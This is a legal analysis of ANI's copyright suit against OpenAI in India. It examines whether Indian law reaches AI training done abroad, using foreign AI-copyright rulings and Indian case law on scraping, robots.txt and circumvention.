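In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court similarly distinguished between preparing the training data, training the model and using the model to answer prompts. It accepted that the text and data mining exceptions can cover copying to prepare the data, but found that they did not cover lyrics memorised in the model. It treated the memorised lyrics and the answers containing them as separate infringements.

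GEMA won at first instance, though Freshfields notes that the decision drew criticism for taking a short-cut to OpenAI's liability. The decision still shows that an exception for one stage may not cover the next. If ANI proves at trial that a model memorised its reports, it could likewise argue that OpenAI needs another justification for the copies that remain in the model, even if fair dealing excuses storing the reports temporarily.

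### Two American rulings on downloaded books

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled within two days of each other in cases against companies that had downloaded pirated books for AI training. Both found on the evidence before them that the training was fair use, but they disagreed about how to treat the downloads.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered how Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had built a library of books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals. It selected books from the library for training but kept the rest.

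Anthropic argued that all of this copying had one purpose, which was training. Alsup rejected the argument and held that "A separate justification was required for each use." He reached three results:

- The copying for training was fair use, because it served a very different purpose from the books themselves.
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use for another reason, since each scan replaced a paper copy and saved space.
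- Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, even though Anthropic used some of those copies for training.

Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books.

Alsup's distinction depended on what Anthropic had done with the copies. The company kept books it had decided not to use for training, so it could not have been keeping them for that purpose. Alsup contrasted this with *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), in which an image search engine copied full-sized pictures, made thumbnails and immediately deleted the full-sized copies. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book by putting it to a fair use later, but he did not base his decision on that view.

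In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that downloading and training were different uses, but held that the court had to consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the authors' books to train its Llama models. Since he found the training "highly transformative", meaning that it gave the books a new purpose, he treated the downloading as transformative too. He expressly disagreed with Alsup on this point.

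Chhabria applied the rule even to a download that Meta made to test whether the books would be useful as training data. He considered this a reasonable first step towards training. Meta had also compared its downloaded books with publishers' catalogues to see whether licences were still worth buying. There was no sign that the comparison involved further copying, so it could not infringe copyright and did not need a separate fair use defence. OpenAI can make the same argument about access if access involves no copying, but a crawler normally makes a copy.

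Chhabria considered the claim about uploading separately from those about downloading and training. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that can upload pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. The authors claimed that these uploads distributed their books unlawfully, and Chhabria left that claim for a later decision. They lost on training and downloading because they had not shown that Meta's models harmed the market for their books, but Chhabria warned that other authors might succeed with better evidence.

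Both judges distinguished the download from the training. Much of the difference between their rulings comes from the evidence about what each company kept. Alsup found that Anthropic had kept many books that it did not use for training, while Chhabria found no evidence that Meta had done so. The rest of the difference is that Chhabria was willing to let the purpose of training justify a download from a pirate site, while Alsup probably was not.

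ANI does not allege that OpenAI took its reports from pirate sites, so it could not repeat the authors' strongest argument in *Bartz*. It could still ask whether OpenAI uses the reports for anything else, because Bansal based his view of fair dealing partly on the finding that OpenAI used them only for training. If evidence at trial showed that OpenAI also kept them as a general archive for other products, then under Alsup's approach, OpenAI would have to justify that storage separately.

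On 27 July, Bansal corrected the paragraph on memorisation by replacing *Bartz* with *Kadrey*. That paragraph does not address whether a court should assess downloading and training together.

### Does this reasoning support the chain of events?

The Indian law firm BananaIP says Bansal refused to separate the storage abroad from earlier acts in the same transaction. *Kadrey* is the best foreign support for that approach, since Chhabria also refused to assess an early step without considering what came later. But he connected two acts of copying, both of which needed an excuse, and he used the purpose of the training to help excuse the download. Bansal connected access, which he did not find to be a restricted act, with storage in another country, and OpenAI's purpose in fetching ANI's reports does not change where it stored them.

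In both American cases, considering the steps together helped the AI company, because it could defend the download by pointing to the training. The authors who sued wanted the steps considered separately so that they could challenge the download even if the training was lawful. In Delhi, the AI company, OpenAI, instead wants the steps considered separately, while ANI wants them considered together.

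OpenAI's position could therefore weaken its defence. If the appeal judges consider each act separately, OpenAI will have to defend any copy its crawler made in India without relying on the fact that training took place in the United States. It could still argue that the copy was a necessary step towards research, but it would then be asking the court to treat the steps as connected for fair dealing and separate for territorial scope.

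ANI has a similar problem. If it insists that collecting and storing its reports are parts of one process, OpenAI can more easily argue that the research purpose covers the whole process. But neither inconsistency settles the territorial argument, because a court may group the acts differently for each question.

The Hamburg approach is less favourable to Bansal's reasoning. A court following it would identify each copy, ask who made it and why, and then look for an exception. It would not treat a later developer's training as part of the dataset maker's download. Common Crawl would therefore be responsible for the copy it made when it crawled ANI's website, and OpenAI for the copy it made when it downloaded the archive.

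A judge could treat the download and the storage as separate reproductions and still apply the Indian Act to storage in the United States, if Indian law contains a rule that allows this when the storage is closely enough connected with India. The German courts separated the copies to decide which exceptions applied, and the court in *Bartz* did so to decide which uses were fair. None of these courts had to decide whether an earlier event could bring a later copy under a particular country's statute.

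The browsing cases help Bansal's defenders on one point, because they show that an act outside the owner's control can affect how the law treats a copy. The copies on the screen and in the cache are excused because the reading is lawful. But the European judges could rely on the reading because Article 5(1) expressly protects copies that enable a lawful use. Bansal did not identify any words in the Indian Act that extend it to a copy made abroad because of access from India.

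## When is scraping unlawful for reasons other than copying?

A publisher with no copyright claim against a scraper may still have another claim. In India, a scraper may need permission to use the computer that holds the pages. It may also break a contract, or commit an offence by getting past a technical barrier. These rules could make a crawler's access to ANI's website unlawful, but in most cases not under copyright law.

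### One operation, several laws

Scraping involves accessing a page and extracting and storing its text, and one law may allow what another forbids. For example, someone who sneaks into a private library to read a novel is trespassing but not infringing copyright. A member who is allowed into the library may still infringe copyright by photocopying the whole novel.

| What the scraper does | Indian law that may apply | What makes it unlawful |
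|---|---|---|
| Uses the website's computer | Information Technology Act, section 43(a) | No permission from the person in charge of the computer |
| Extracts the text | Information Technology Act, section 43(b) | No permission to download, copy or extract data |
| Gets past a technical barrier | Copyright Act, section 65A | An intention to infringe copyright |
| Ignores the website's terms | Contract law | The scraper had agreed to the terms |
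| Stores the text | Copyright Act, sections 14 and 51 | No licence, and no exception such as fair dealing |

### Permission to use a computer

The *Information Technology Act, 2000* (the IT Act) is India's main statute on computer misuse. Section 43, reproduced in the Income Tax Department's *Penalties, Compensation and Adjudication*, lists accessing a computer separately from downloading, copying or extracting data. Anyone who does either without permission from the computer's owner or the person in charge of it must compensate the people affected.

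The IT Act defines access broadly enough to include communicating with a computer's memory, so a crawler's request for a page counts as access even before the page arrives. The Act also defines "information" to include text, so a news report counts as information that a scraper can extract.

"Permission" is the difficult word to apply. A web server exists to answer requests, so a publisher with an open website permits at least ordinary readers to request its pages. ANI would have to show that this permission did not extend to crawlers, or that it covered reading the text but not collecting it for training.

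An express refusal of permission would help ANI a good deal. Section 43 applies when a visitor lacks permission, whether or not the visitor had to get past a barrier, so a refusal could matter even if it did nothing to block a crawler.

Section 66 makes the same acts a crime if the person acts dishonestly or fraudulently, with a penalty of up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 rupees, or both. An allegation of fraud would be weak if the crawler openly identified itself as OpenAI's GPTBot, and stronger if it pretended to be thousands of human readers.

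ANI could bring a claim under section 43 of the IT Act as well as its copyright claim, because the IT Act expressly preserves rights under the Copyright Act. But government-appointed adjudicating officers, not the ordinary courts, hear section 43 claims of up to 50 million rupees. None of the four issues that the Delhi High Court framed in 2024 concerns the IT Act.

### Acts abroad that involve a computer in India

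Under section 1(2), the IT Act applies to contraventions "committed outside India by any person", unless the Act provides otherwise. Section 75 requires that such conduct involve a computer, computer system or network in India. Suppose ANI keeps its pages on a server in Delhi and tells OpenAI not to crawl them. If a crawler in Virginia fetches them anyway, the IT Act can apply because the server is in India. If the server were in Singapore, the Act probably would not apply.

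The Copyright Act has no such clause, and its section 1(2) extends it only to the whole of India. This contrast gives OpenAI some support, since it shows that Parliament knows how to apply a statute to conduct abroad and specify the necessary link with India. The omission is unsurprising in a 1957 Act, but Parliament also added no such clause in 2012, when it amended the Act to deal with the internet, twelve years after passing the IT Act.

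The contrast does not decide the case for OpenAI, because Bansal accepts that the Copyright Act does not apply outside India. He and OpenAI disagree about whether storage in the United States is a purely foreign act if it began with access from India, and section 75 does not resolve that question. ANI also cannot rely on section 75 for its copyright claim, because the section extends only the IT Act's prohibitions beyond India.

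Bansal's phrase "access from India" would fit the IT Act rather well, because whether that Act applies can depend on the location of the computer that supplied the page. He identified no provision of the Copyright Act that gives this location the same role.

### Getting past a technical barrier

Section 65A, which Parliament added in 2012, is the closest thing in the Copyright Act to a rule against unauthorised access. A person commits an offence by circumventing an effective technological measure applied to protect a right under the Act, if they intend to infringe that right. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine.

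Controlling access is not one of the copyright owner's rights, so a barrier that only stops people from reading would not obviously qualify. ANI could answer that a barrier against crawlers protects its reproduction right, because crawlers copy the pages they receive. That argument seems reasonable, but ANI would still have to prove that OpenAI intended to infringe.

If fair dealing covers storage for training, a developer who breaks a barrier only to store works for that purpose does not intend to infringe. Section 65A also allows circumvention for any purpose that the Act does not expressly prohibit. A prosecutor would therefore first have to win much of the argument about copying that ANI provisionally lost in July.

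### Website terms and earlier Indian suits

A publisher can forbid scraping in its terms of use, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. A visitor who ticks a box accepting the terms before entering a site has plainly agreed. A link to the terms at the bottom of a page is much weaker evidence of agreement, particularly when the visitor is a program. A publisher can strengthen its case by sending the terms to the crawler's operator, although an operator who continues scraping after receiving them may be refusing the contract.

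In the paragraphs on how OpenAI obtained ANI's reports, Bansal mentions no terms of use on ANI's website. Even if ANI could prove a breach of such terms, it would normally recover only the loss the breach caused, and it has not yet shown that it lost subscribers or revenue.

Indian courts have said little about scraping. In 2016 the classified-advertising company OLX complained that Padawan, another company, was copying advertisements from its website and posting them on thegooddeal.in. OLX pleaded breach of its terms of use and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property, in this case OLX's computers). The Delhi High Court made an interim order against Padawan in March, but it concerned OLX's copyright and trademark.

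Padawan then closed its site and did not appear in court. On 15 December 2016, Justice Endlaw granted OLX a permanent injunction in *OLX BV & Ors v. Padawan Ltd & Ors*, based on the pleadings and documents. The three-page order contains no reasoning on whether scraping breaches a contract or amounts to trespass. A later claimant can cite it as an example of an injunction, but it is very weak authority for the legal theories OLX pleaded.

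Just Dial, an Indian business directory, made similar claims in a suit recorded in an order of the Delhi High Court (2022), alleging "data theft", copyright infringement, trademark infringement and unfair competition. A claimant still has to establish each wrong separately, because the label "data theft" does not identify which statute the defendant broke.

### Permission in the July judgment

ANI and its supporters argued that fair dealing protects electronic storage only if the stored copy is lawful. The digital news publishers added that the developer must have had lawful access to the work, and that OpenAI did not because it had no licence. That inference is doubtful, since nobody needs a copyright licence to read an open web page. Scaria, one of the amici, replied that Parliament had made lawful access a condition of other exceptions but not of this one.

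Bansal agreed with Scaria's conclusion. The explanation to the fair dealing clause refers to "any computer programme which is not itself an infringing copy", and he argued that this condition applies only to computer programs. Otherwise, he reasoned, a researcher could photocopy a page from a library book but not scan it for the same purpose.

He added in paragraph 200 that ANI would fail even on its own reading. Its reports were freely available and, according to the Delhi High Court judgment, ANI did not allege that OpenAI had bypassed a paywall or used an unauthorised source.

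Bansal returned to the question of permission in paragraphs 262 and 263, where he treated ANI's failure to block OpenAI's crawlers as a reason not to grant an injunction. He suggested that subscribers who also had not blocked the crawlers might have had commercial reasons.

These paragraphs concern only the balance of convenience. They do not hold that a publisher who fails to block crawlers consents to copying. Under section 51, a person who copies needs a licence or an exception, and the owner does not have to object in advance.

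The point about blocking is also much stronger for future scraping than for past scraping. OpenAI announced GPTBot only after GPT-4's training cut-off, so ANI could not have blocked it by name in time. ANI could have blocked Common Crawl's crawler alone, or all crawlers, including those of search engines that send it readers. A block put up today does not remove anything from a collection that a developer already holds.

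ANI can at least require subscribers to block AI crawlers under new licences. Some may refuse because they want their pages to appear in AI search results.

### What robots.txt does

Website owners usually opt out with a text file called robots.txt, placed at the site's main address. The file lists crawlers and the parts of the site each should avoid. To exclude GPTBot completely, the owner writes one line with the crawler's name and another that disallows every page. A compliant crawler reads the file before requesting anything else and skips the pages listed.

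The crawler itself has to read and follow robots.txt. If its operator programs it to ignore the file, the website's server will still send the pages. The internet standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, therefore states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization."

A publisher that wants to block crawlers has to configure its server to reject their requests. It can refuse connections from a crawler's known network addresses, require a password, or set a test that a human's browser passes and most crawlers fail. Bansal wrote that ANI could block crawlers, but he did not distinguish these measures from robots.txt. The difference would matter under section 65A, because a file that only asks crawlers to stay away and leaves the page open is hardly an "effective technological measure".

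Robots.txt does not block access, but that may matter less under section 43 of the IT Act, because a crawler's operator who reads the file knows that the owner has not given permission. An Indian court could therefore find that a crawler ignoring robots.txt lacked permission, even though it circumvented nothing. OpenAI would reply that an owner whose server sends pages to anyone who requests them permits those requests, whatever robots.txt contains. ANI would have the stronger argument where OpenAI had promised to obey the file, as it does for GPTBot.

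### Foreign cases on public pages

American courts have been reluctant to treat the scraping of public pages as computer misuse. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave, and LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The federal appeals court for the western United States found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking statute, likely does not cover pages that anyone can open without a password. On that view, opening such pages requires no authorisation, so a website owner cannot make scraping them a violation of the Act by demanding that it stop.

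An Indian court could follow the reasoning in *hiQ*, but the statutes differ. The American court read "without authorization" narrowly, partly because the phrase defines a crime. Section 43 provides for compensation, while section 66 creates a separate offence for dishonest or fraudulent conduct. *hiQ* therefore seems more persuasive on section 66 than on section 43.

LinkedIn eventually won on a different ground. Later in 2022, the trial court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

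In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued Bright Data for scraping public posts from its site and selling them. Judge Alsup dismissed the complaint. He held that X could not use state contract law to create its own private copyright in posts that belonged to its users. X's claims about access failed because it had not adequately alleged that the scraping harmed its servers.

ANI owns its reports, so it would not face quite the same objection, but it could face a similar one if it used contract or unjust enrichment to charge for copying that the Copyright Act permits. ANI argued before Bansal that OpenAI was "unjustly enriching itself". A New York court dismissed the American publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI because, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), the claim sought to protect rights equivalent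 to copyright. Section 16 of India's Copyright Act could support the same result, because it rules out any "similar right" outside legislation.

The EU Court of Justice was more willing to let websites restrict scraping by contract in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a price-comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms against commercial scraping. EU law voids contract terms that take away certain rights of lawful users of a protected database. The court held that this rule did not apply to a database protected by neither copyright nor the EU's special database right. Ryanair was therefore freer to restrict scraping by contract than if it had held either right, which is almost the reverse of Alsup's reasoning.

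Some companies now sue over scraping without relying on copyright. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against several scraping companies, Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract, trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

### Is evading a crawler block circumvention?

Recent American suits have relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing a digital lock that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Unlike India's section 65A, section 1201 makes bypassing the lock a wrong in itself, though courts disagree about whether the claimant must also show a link to infringement.

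Ziff Davis, which owns *Mashable* and *CNET*, alleged that OpenAI reprogrammed GPTBot to ignore robots.txt after employees found that obeying it hindered their work. Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, assumed this was true but dismissed the claim. He had compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign three days earlier. A robots.txt file does not control access, because it affects a crawler only if the crawler's creator chooses to obey it.

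The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the decision concerns only section 1201. It does not decide whether ignoring robots.txt could support a claim for trespass or computer misuse, though Goldman expects scrapers to cite the decision in those cases too.

Two courts have since considered a real barrier. Google's SearchGuard sends each unfamiliar visitor a small program, which a normal browser runs without the user noticing. SerpApi, which sells Google's search results, allegedly disguised its automated requests as human ones and shared each successful pass among many machines.

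Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity for using this method to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. A New York federal court let the main claims proceed in July 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text that any human could read. The court compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

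Google had less success with its own suit in California. On 20 July the judge accepted that SerpApi's alleged disguises could be circumvention. But ordinary search results are not copyrighted works, and according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), Google had not shown that the owners of licensed images had authorised SearchGuard. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that she dismissed the remaining claims on 9 November and gave Google until the end of the month to amend them. She found that Google had not shown the necessary authority through its licence from Reddit, although the New York court had accepted Reddit's more detailed account of its arrangements with Google.

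Both decisions came before trial and addressed only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. They suggest that an American publisher in ANI's position would do best to install a real barrier on its own site. The publisher would own the reports and would have authorised the barrier itself, so it would avoid both of Google's problems.

The same barrier might not be enough in India. In the California case, Search Engine Journal reports, the judge held that SearchGuard did not have to be aimed narrowly at copyrighted material. India's Section 65A, by contrast, requires a measure applied to protect rights under the Copyright Act. The New York court dismissed one of Reddit's claims on the related ground that SearchGuard controls access to the text but not what people do with it afterwards. A defendant in Delhi could argue that such a measure protects only access, which is not a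 right the Indian Act recognises.

### What unauthorised access would mean for OpenAI

If evidence at trial showed that a crawler working for OpenAI had disguised itself to get past a block on a server in Delhi, ANI could claim compensation under section 43, and the police could investigate under section 66. If OpenAI also intended to infringe, it might have committed an offence under section 65A of the Copyright Act, but that offence is circumvention, which is separate from infringement. Section 14 would still give ANI no exclusive right over access, and the training claim would still depend on the copies OpenAI made.

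Unlawful access also would not change where those copies were made. If someone steals a manuscript from a house in Delhi and photocopies it in Dubai, an Indian court can punish the theft because it happened in India, but the photocopying still happened in Dubai.

Unauthorised access could affect copyright indirectly, by removing an exception that would have allowed the copying. EU law expressly lets an owner withdraw works from the text and data mining exception for businesses by reserving the right in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable notice online. A developer that ignores the notice loses the exception and infringes by copying the works. India's fair dealing clause contains no such rule. A judge might still consider it unfair to use a disguised crawler, but none of Bansal's three questions about fairness concerned how OpenAI obtained the text.

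A claim under section 43 would also be worth less to ANI than a copyright claim. Compensation would depend on the harm caused by the unauthorised access or extraction, such as the cost of answering a large number of requests. ANI would have difficulty recovering a licence fee for training on that basis.

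## Do earlier Indian cases support applying Indian law to training abroad?

Earlier Indian cases strongly support the Delhi High Court's power to hear ANI's suit, but they give little support for applying the Copyright Act to copying in the United States. Bansal relied on two of them. One left the territorial question for trial, and the other concerned pirated lessons circulating in Delhi. Two other cases more closely resemble the chain of events in his argument, but in both, the step in India was itself the alleged wrong.

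### Section 1(2) and the powers of Parliament

Section 1(2) of the Copyright Act extends the Act to the whole of India. Most Indian statutes have a similar clause. Courts presume that a statute applies only within India unless its words show otherwise, so they infer that an infringing act must take place there. But Bansal and OpenAI disagree about how to locate an act that involves two countries, and section 1(2) has no rule for that.

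The Act's import rules give OpenAI some support. Section 51 prohibits importing infringing copies, and section 2(m) defines these as copies "made or imported in contravention" of the Act. If the Act already covered copying in Singapore, Parliament would have had less need to separately prohibit bringing the copy into India. This isn't conclusive, because the import rule also applies to traders who did not make the copies.

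Parliament could have gone further, because Article 245 of the Constitution provides that a law made by Parliament is not invalid merely because it operates outside India. In *GVK Industries v. Income Tax Officer* (2011), five judges of the Supreme Court considered the limits of this power. GVK, an Indian power company, had paid a Swiss firm for advice on raising finance, and the tax authorities treated the fee as taxable in India. The court held that Parliament may legislate about events abroad if they affect India or its people, or can be expected to. The connection must be real but need not be of any particular strength.

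A law covering training abroad on Indian news would very probably pass that test, especially if it applied to companies that sell chatbots in India. But *GVK* concerns what Parliament may enact, not how a court should read a statute in which Parliament has not used this power. The case helps OpenAI slightly, because a court has less reason to extend an Act that Parliament is free to extend itself.

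### Blueberry Books and the 33 downloads

Blueberry Books, a Delhi publisher of children's stories, sued several technology companies, alleging that an app called Story Time for Kids copied four of its stories. Amazon, which sold the stories for 99 cents each in its American app store, asked the court to remove it from the suit. Amazon's records showed 33 downloads, worth about $24.75 in total, all by customers in the United States.

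In *Blueberry Books and Others Vs Google India Pvt. Ltd. and Others* (2013), Justice Muralidhar agreed to remove Amazon from the case. He held that the Act operates only within India, so Blueberry had to show that the infringement happened there. OpenAI now makes almost the same argument.

Blueberry appealed, and two judges of the same court reversed his order. Justice Bhat (2016), in *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors*, called it "undeniable" that the Act applies territorially, but held that this did not stop the court from hearing the case. Because Blueberry was based in Delhi and Amazon did business in India, the court had jurisdiction even if Amazon was right that the infringement had happened elsewhere.

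In the paragraph that Bansal quotes, Bhat then turned to Amazon's argument that the Act did not apply to infringements in the United States. He refused to accept it at that stage because it depended on Amazon's own account of its download restrictions and sales, which Blueberry was entitled to contest. The judges therefore left the territorial point for trial. Bansal is right that they "did not uphold" Amazon's contention, but AZB & Partners overstate the decision by describing it as the rejection of a similar defence.

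Bhat's reason for waiting applies only partly to OpenAI. If Amazon's records were wrong and a reader in Delhi had downloaded a story, there would have been copying in India. In ANI's case, nobody disputes that the servers holding the training data are in the United States, so the court does not need a trial to establish that. It may need one to establish where the crawlers ran, and *Blueberry Books* is reasonable authority for waiting for that evidence. It therefore supports Bansal's conclusion that he could not rule out the Act "at this stage", but not his reasoning about a chain of events.

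OpenAI also relied on the case, according to the Delhi High Court's July judgment, although its counsel had called the case irrelevant to jurisdiction over the training claim. These positions are compatible because OpenAI could cite Bhat on the Act's territorial limits while denying that his ruling on jurisdiction covered training. Bhat's statement about those limits carries weight in the present appeal because a two-judge bench ordinarily follows an earlier bench of the same size or refers the point to a larger one. But Bansal already accepts that the Act is territorial, so the statement alone is not enough for OpenAI to win the appeal.

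One passage in Muralidhar's order resembles Bansal's chain of events. Muralidhar kept Apple's Indian subsidiary in the suit because users could reach the iTunes store through its website, and he called this "the first step towards downloading" the stories. But he was deciding only whether the subsidiary might be involved. He left the question of whether anyone could download the stories in India that way to be settled by evidence. Both the first step and the possible copying were in India.

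### Did the infringement in Neetu Singh happen in India?

Neetu Singh teaches students preparing for competitive examinations, including those for government jobs. Users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing her videos and books without permission, and some charged for them. Telegram blocked the channels she reported, but new ones kept appearing. One replacement appeared the day after Telegram blocked the original. For another, the operator had only changed a number in the channel's address from 1212 to 1213. Singh asked the court to make Telegram reveal who ran the channels.

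In *Neetu Singh & Anr. v. Telegram FZ LLC & Ors* (2022), Telegram, whose counsel Amit Sibal now represents OpenAI, argued that its data was in Singapore and that Singapore's privacy law prevented disclosure. Justice Prathiba Singh rejected the argument and ordered Telegram to give the court the operators' phone numbers, email addresses and other details in a sealed cover.

Justice Singh found that the infringement "has happened in Delhi" because the works were circulating there. She also thought the uploaders were probably in India, since the material was for Indian examinations. She said copyright owners could not be left "completely remediless" just because the server was in Singapore, and that courts could not strictly apply traditional ideas of territory to cloud storage. Bansal quoted this passage and called its reasoning "fully applicable" to OpenAI.

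OpenAI responds that the infringement in *Neetu Singh* occurred in India, and this distinction seems sound. Telegram's servers were abroad, but students in Delhi received the pirated lessons, and moving the servers would not have changed that. In ANI's training claim, the storage itself is the alleged infringement, so any infringement would occur where the servers are. Bansal himself noted that the Telegram data was circulating within the court's jurisdiction, which is not true of OpenAI's stored training data.

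The two decisions also concern different questions. In Singh, the court found a prima facie case of infringement by the unknown channel operators, but said that ordering disclosure was not a comment on Telegram's liability. A court may order a company to identify infringers without deciding that the Copyright Act applies to the company's own storage abroad.

ANI's position also differs from Neetu Singh's. She could not claim damages from people she could not identify without Telegram's help, whereas ANI knows that OpenAI stored its works. ANI can sue in India over ChatGPT's answers or in the United States over the storage. Justice Singh noted that Neetu Singh's works would have copyright protection in Singapore under the Berne Convention.

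Another passage in the decision, which Bansal did not quote, may be more useful to ANI. Justice Singh wrote that even if some of the people and devices involved were abroad, Indian law would treat devices in India "from which the transmission originates" as relevant. ANI could compare this with the transmission of its articles to OpenAI. But Justice Singh was describing infringers who sent out pirated copies, whereas ANI's own server sends authorised copies of the pages on its website.

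Professor Scaria, one of the amici, had cited both *Blueberry Books* and *Neetu Singh* to Bansal, apparently to show that the court could hear the suit. Bansal relied on them to conclude that the Act covered the training, but Scaria had agreed with OpenAI that it did not.

### Why Exphar and Banyan Tree do not help

Lawyers on both sides also discussed *Exphar v. Eupharma* (2004) and *Banyan Tree v. Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009), which concern where a claimant may sue.

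In *Exphar*, a dispute between drug companies, the Supreme Court held that section 62(2) of the Copyright Act gives owners an additional place to sue. Parliament wanted to help owners who might not sue if the proper court was too far from home. This is why ANI can sue in Delhi. In a later case that Bhat quoted at length, *Indian Performing Rights Society v. Sanjay Dalia* (2015), the Supreme Court stopped owners from abusing the rule by suing at a distant branch office when the dispute arose where they have their head office. Because section 62(2) is about the owner's convenience, it cannot show where someone else copied the work.

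In *Banyan Tree*, a Singapore hotel company sued a Hyderabad business in Delhi over a name, though neither was based there. The Delhi High Court held that a website's mere availability in Delhi was not enough for jurisdiction, and required purposeful availment, the test that OpenAI's counsel called limited. The hotel company could otherwise have sued elsewhere in India under the same Indian law, so the judges did not have to consider how far that law reached.

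ANI's supporters cited *Banyan Tree* because OpenAI has paying subscribers in Delhi, but this too bears only on jurisdiction.

### Uploading from India in Swami Ramdev

Justice Prathiba Singh (2019) decided a case closer to the question about training, *Swami Ramdev & Anr. v. Facebook, Inc. & Ors*, three years before the Telegram ruling. Ramdev, a yoga teacher, complained of online videos that repeated allegations from a book about him. A Delhi judge had already barred the publisher from selling the book unless it removed the offending passages. Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed to block the videos for users in India but objected to removing them worldwide.

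Justice Singh ordered the companies to remove worldwide the videos uploaded from Indian internet addresses, but only to block users in India from seeing those uploaded from abroad. She reasoned that a person who uploads unlawful material from India commits the unlawful act in India, even if the platform then copies the material to servers in other countries.

This case is the best Indian support for Bansal's chain of events. Because the first step took place in India, an Indian court could control later copies abroad, and Justice Singh refused to consider only the place where the data ended up. In practice, her order also applied an Indian court's view of defamation to viewers everywhere, so it went beyond deciding where Ramdev could sue.

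But the first step in *Ramdev*, uploading a defamatory video, was itself the alleged wrong because it published the video. Requesting an article from ANI's website is not a restricted act under the Copyright Act. Justice Singh also relied on the wording of the Information Technology Act, which requires a platform to remove unlawful material from the "computer resource" where it resides. She read "computer resource" to mean the platform's whole global network. Section 75 of that Act expressly covers some conduct abroad, and the Copyright Act has no equivalent provision.

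The other half of her order helps OpenAI. For videos uploaded from abroad, she held that the unlawful act was their dissemination in India, and she limited the order to that. If OpenAI's crawlers were all abroad, Indian law would, on the same approach, apply to ChatGPT's answers in India but not to the stored articles.

*Ramdev* would help ANI much more if evidence showed that a crawler in India had copied ANI's articles and sent them to the United States. ANI could then point to an act in India that the Copyright Act restricts, followed by further copying abroad. It could argue that, as in *Ramdev*, a court dealing with an unlawful act in India can also deal with the copies that result from it. ANI would still have to show that this reasoning applies despite the difference between the two statutes.

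The decision is also under appeal, which Facebook filed within days, and all of Justice Singh's views in it were provisional. Bar and Bench's *Global disabling of social media posts* quotes the appeal judges, including Muralidhar, as saying that no court had yet decided the issues. They did not suspend the order, but according to Madhyamam's *Delhi HC admits Facebook appeal against global takedown of content*, they barred Ramdev from starting contempt proceedings until they decided the appeal. Facebook could therefore leave the videos up abroad without immediate punishment.

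More than five years later, the appeals by Facebook, Google and Twitter had still not been heard. In February 2025, Justice Palli postponed them to July because a lawyer was unavailable (*Facebook, Inc vs Swami Ramdev & Ors*, 2025). Bar and Bench's *Dhruv Rathee video on Hindu deities eating meat withheld in India* reports that the question came up again in a case about a YouTuber's video, where Google's counsel told the judge that worldwide removal was still pending before a Division Bench. LiveLaw's *YouTube tells Delhi High Court it has withheld Dhruv Rathee’s video* (2026) dates the statement to 11 August 2026.

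### Pirated cassettes on their way to Nepal

In *Gramophone Company v. Birendra Bahadur Pandey* (1984), a shipment of pirated music cassettes arrived in Calcutta from Singapore on its way to a buyer in landlocked Nepal. The Gramophone Company of India tried to have the cassettes stopped as illegal imports. The Calcutta High Court held on appeal that goods merely passing through India are not imported into it.

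The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "import" in the Copyright Act means bringing goods into India from outside, whether or not anyone intends to sell them there. The Indian authorities could therefore act against cassettes that were in the country only briefly.

*Gramophone* gives Bansal some support because the Copyright Act applied to a shipment's passage through India, even though the shipment began and ended abroad. OpenAI therefore cannot argue that the Act is irrelevant whenever the last step takes place abroad. The Supreme Court also read the Act broadly in a way that made piracy harder, and its decisions bind every other Indian court.

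But the Supreme Court was interpreting a word in the Act, and the cassettes were in India. The court did not have to decide whether the person who recorded them abroad had infringed Indian copyright. ANI's articles went out of India rather than into it, and section 51 does not mention exports.

A judge following *Gramophone* would look for something done in India that the Copyright Act lists and apply the Act to it, so ANI would again need a copy made by a crawler in India. ANI would find it harder to rely on the import rule itself, because the stored articles remain in the United States.

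### Should a court or Parliament prevent evasion?

Bansal feared that infringers would escape Indian law by moving the last step abroad, and Justice Singh in the Telegram case and the Supreme Court in *Gramophone* had similar concerns. Singh wrote that copyright law must evolve with technology to provide effective remedies. Bansal took this approach elsewhere in his judgment by reading "research" to include machine learning. ANI can reasonably ask why he can update that word but not the Act's territorial limits.

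One answer is that "research" is a general term that can cover activities nobody foresaw when Parliament chose it, whereas "India" names a territory, which new technology does not expand.

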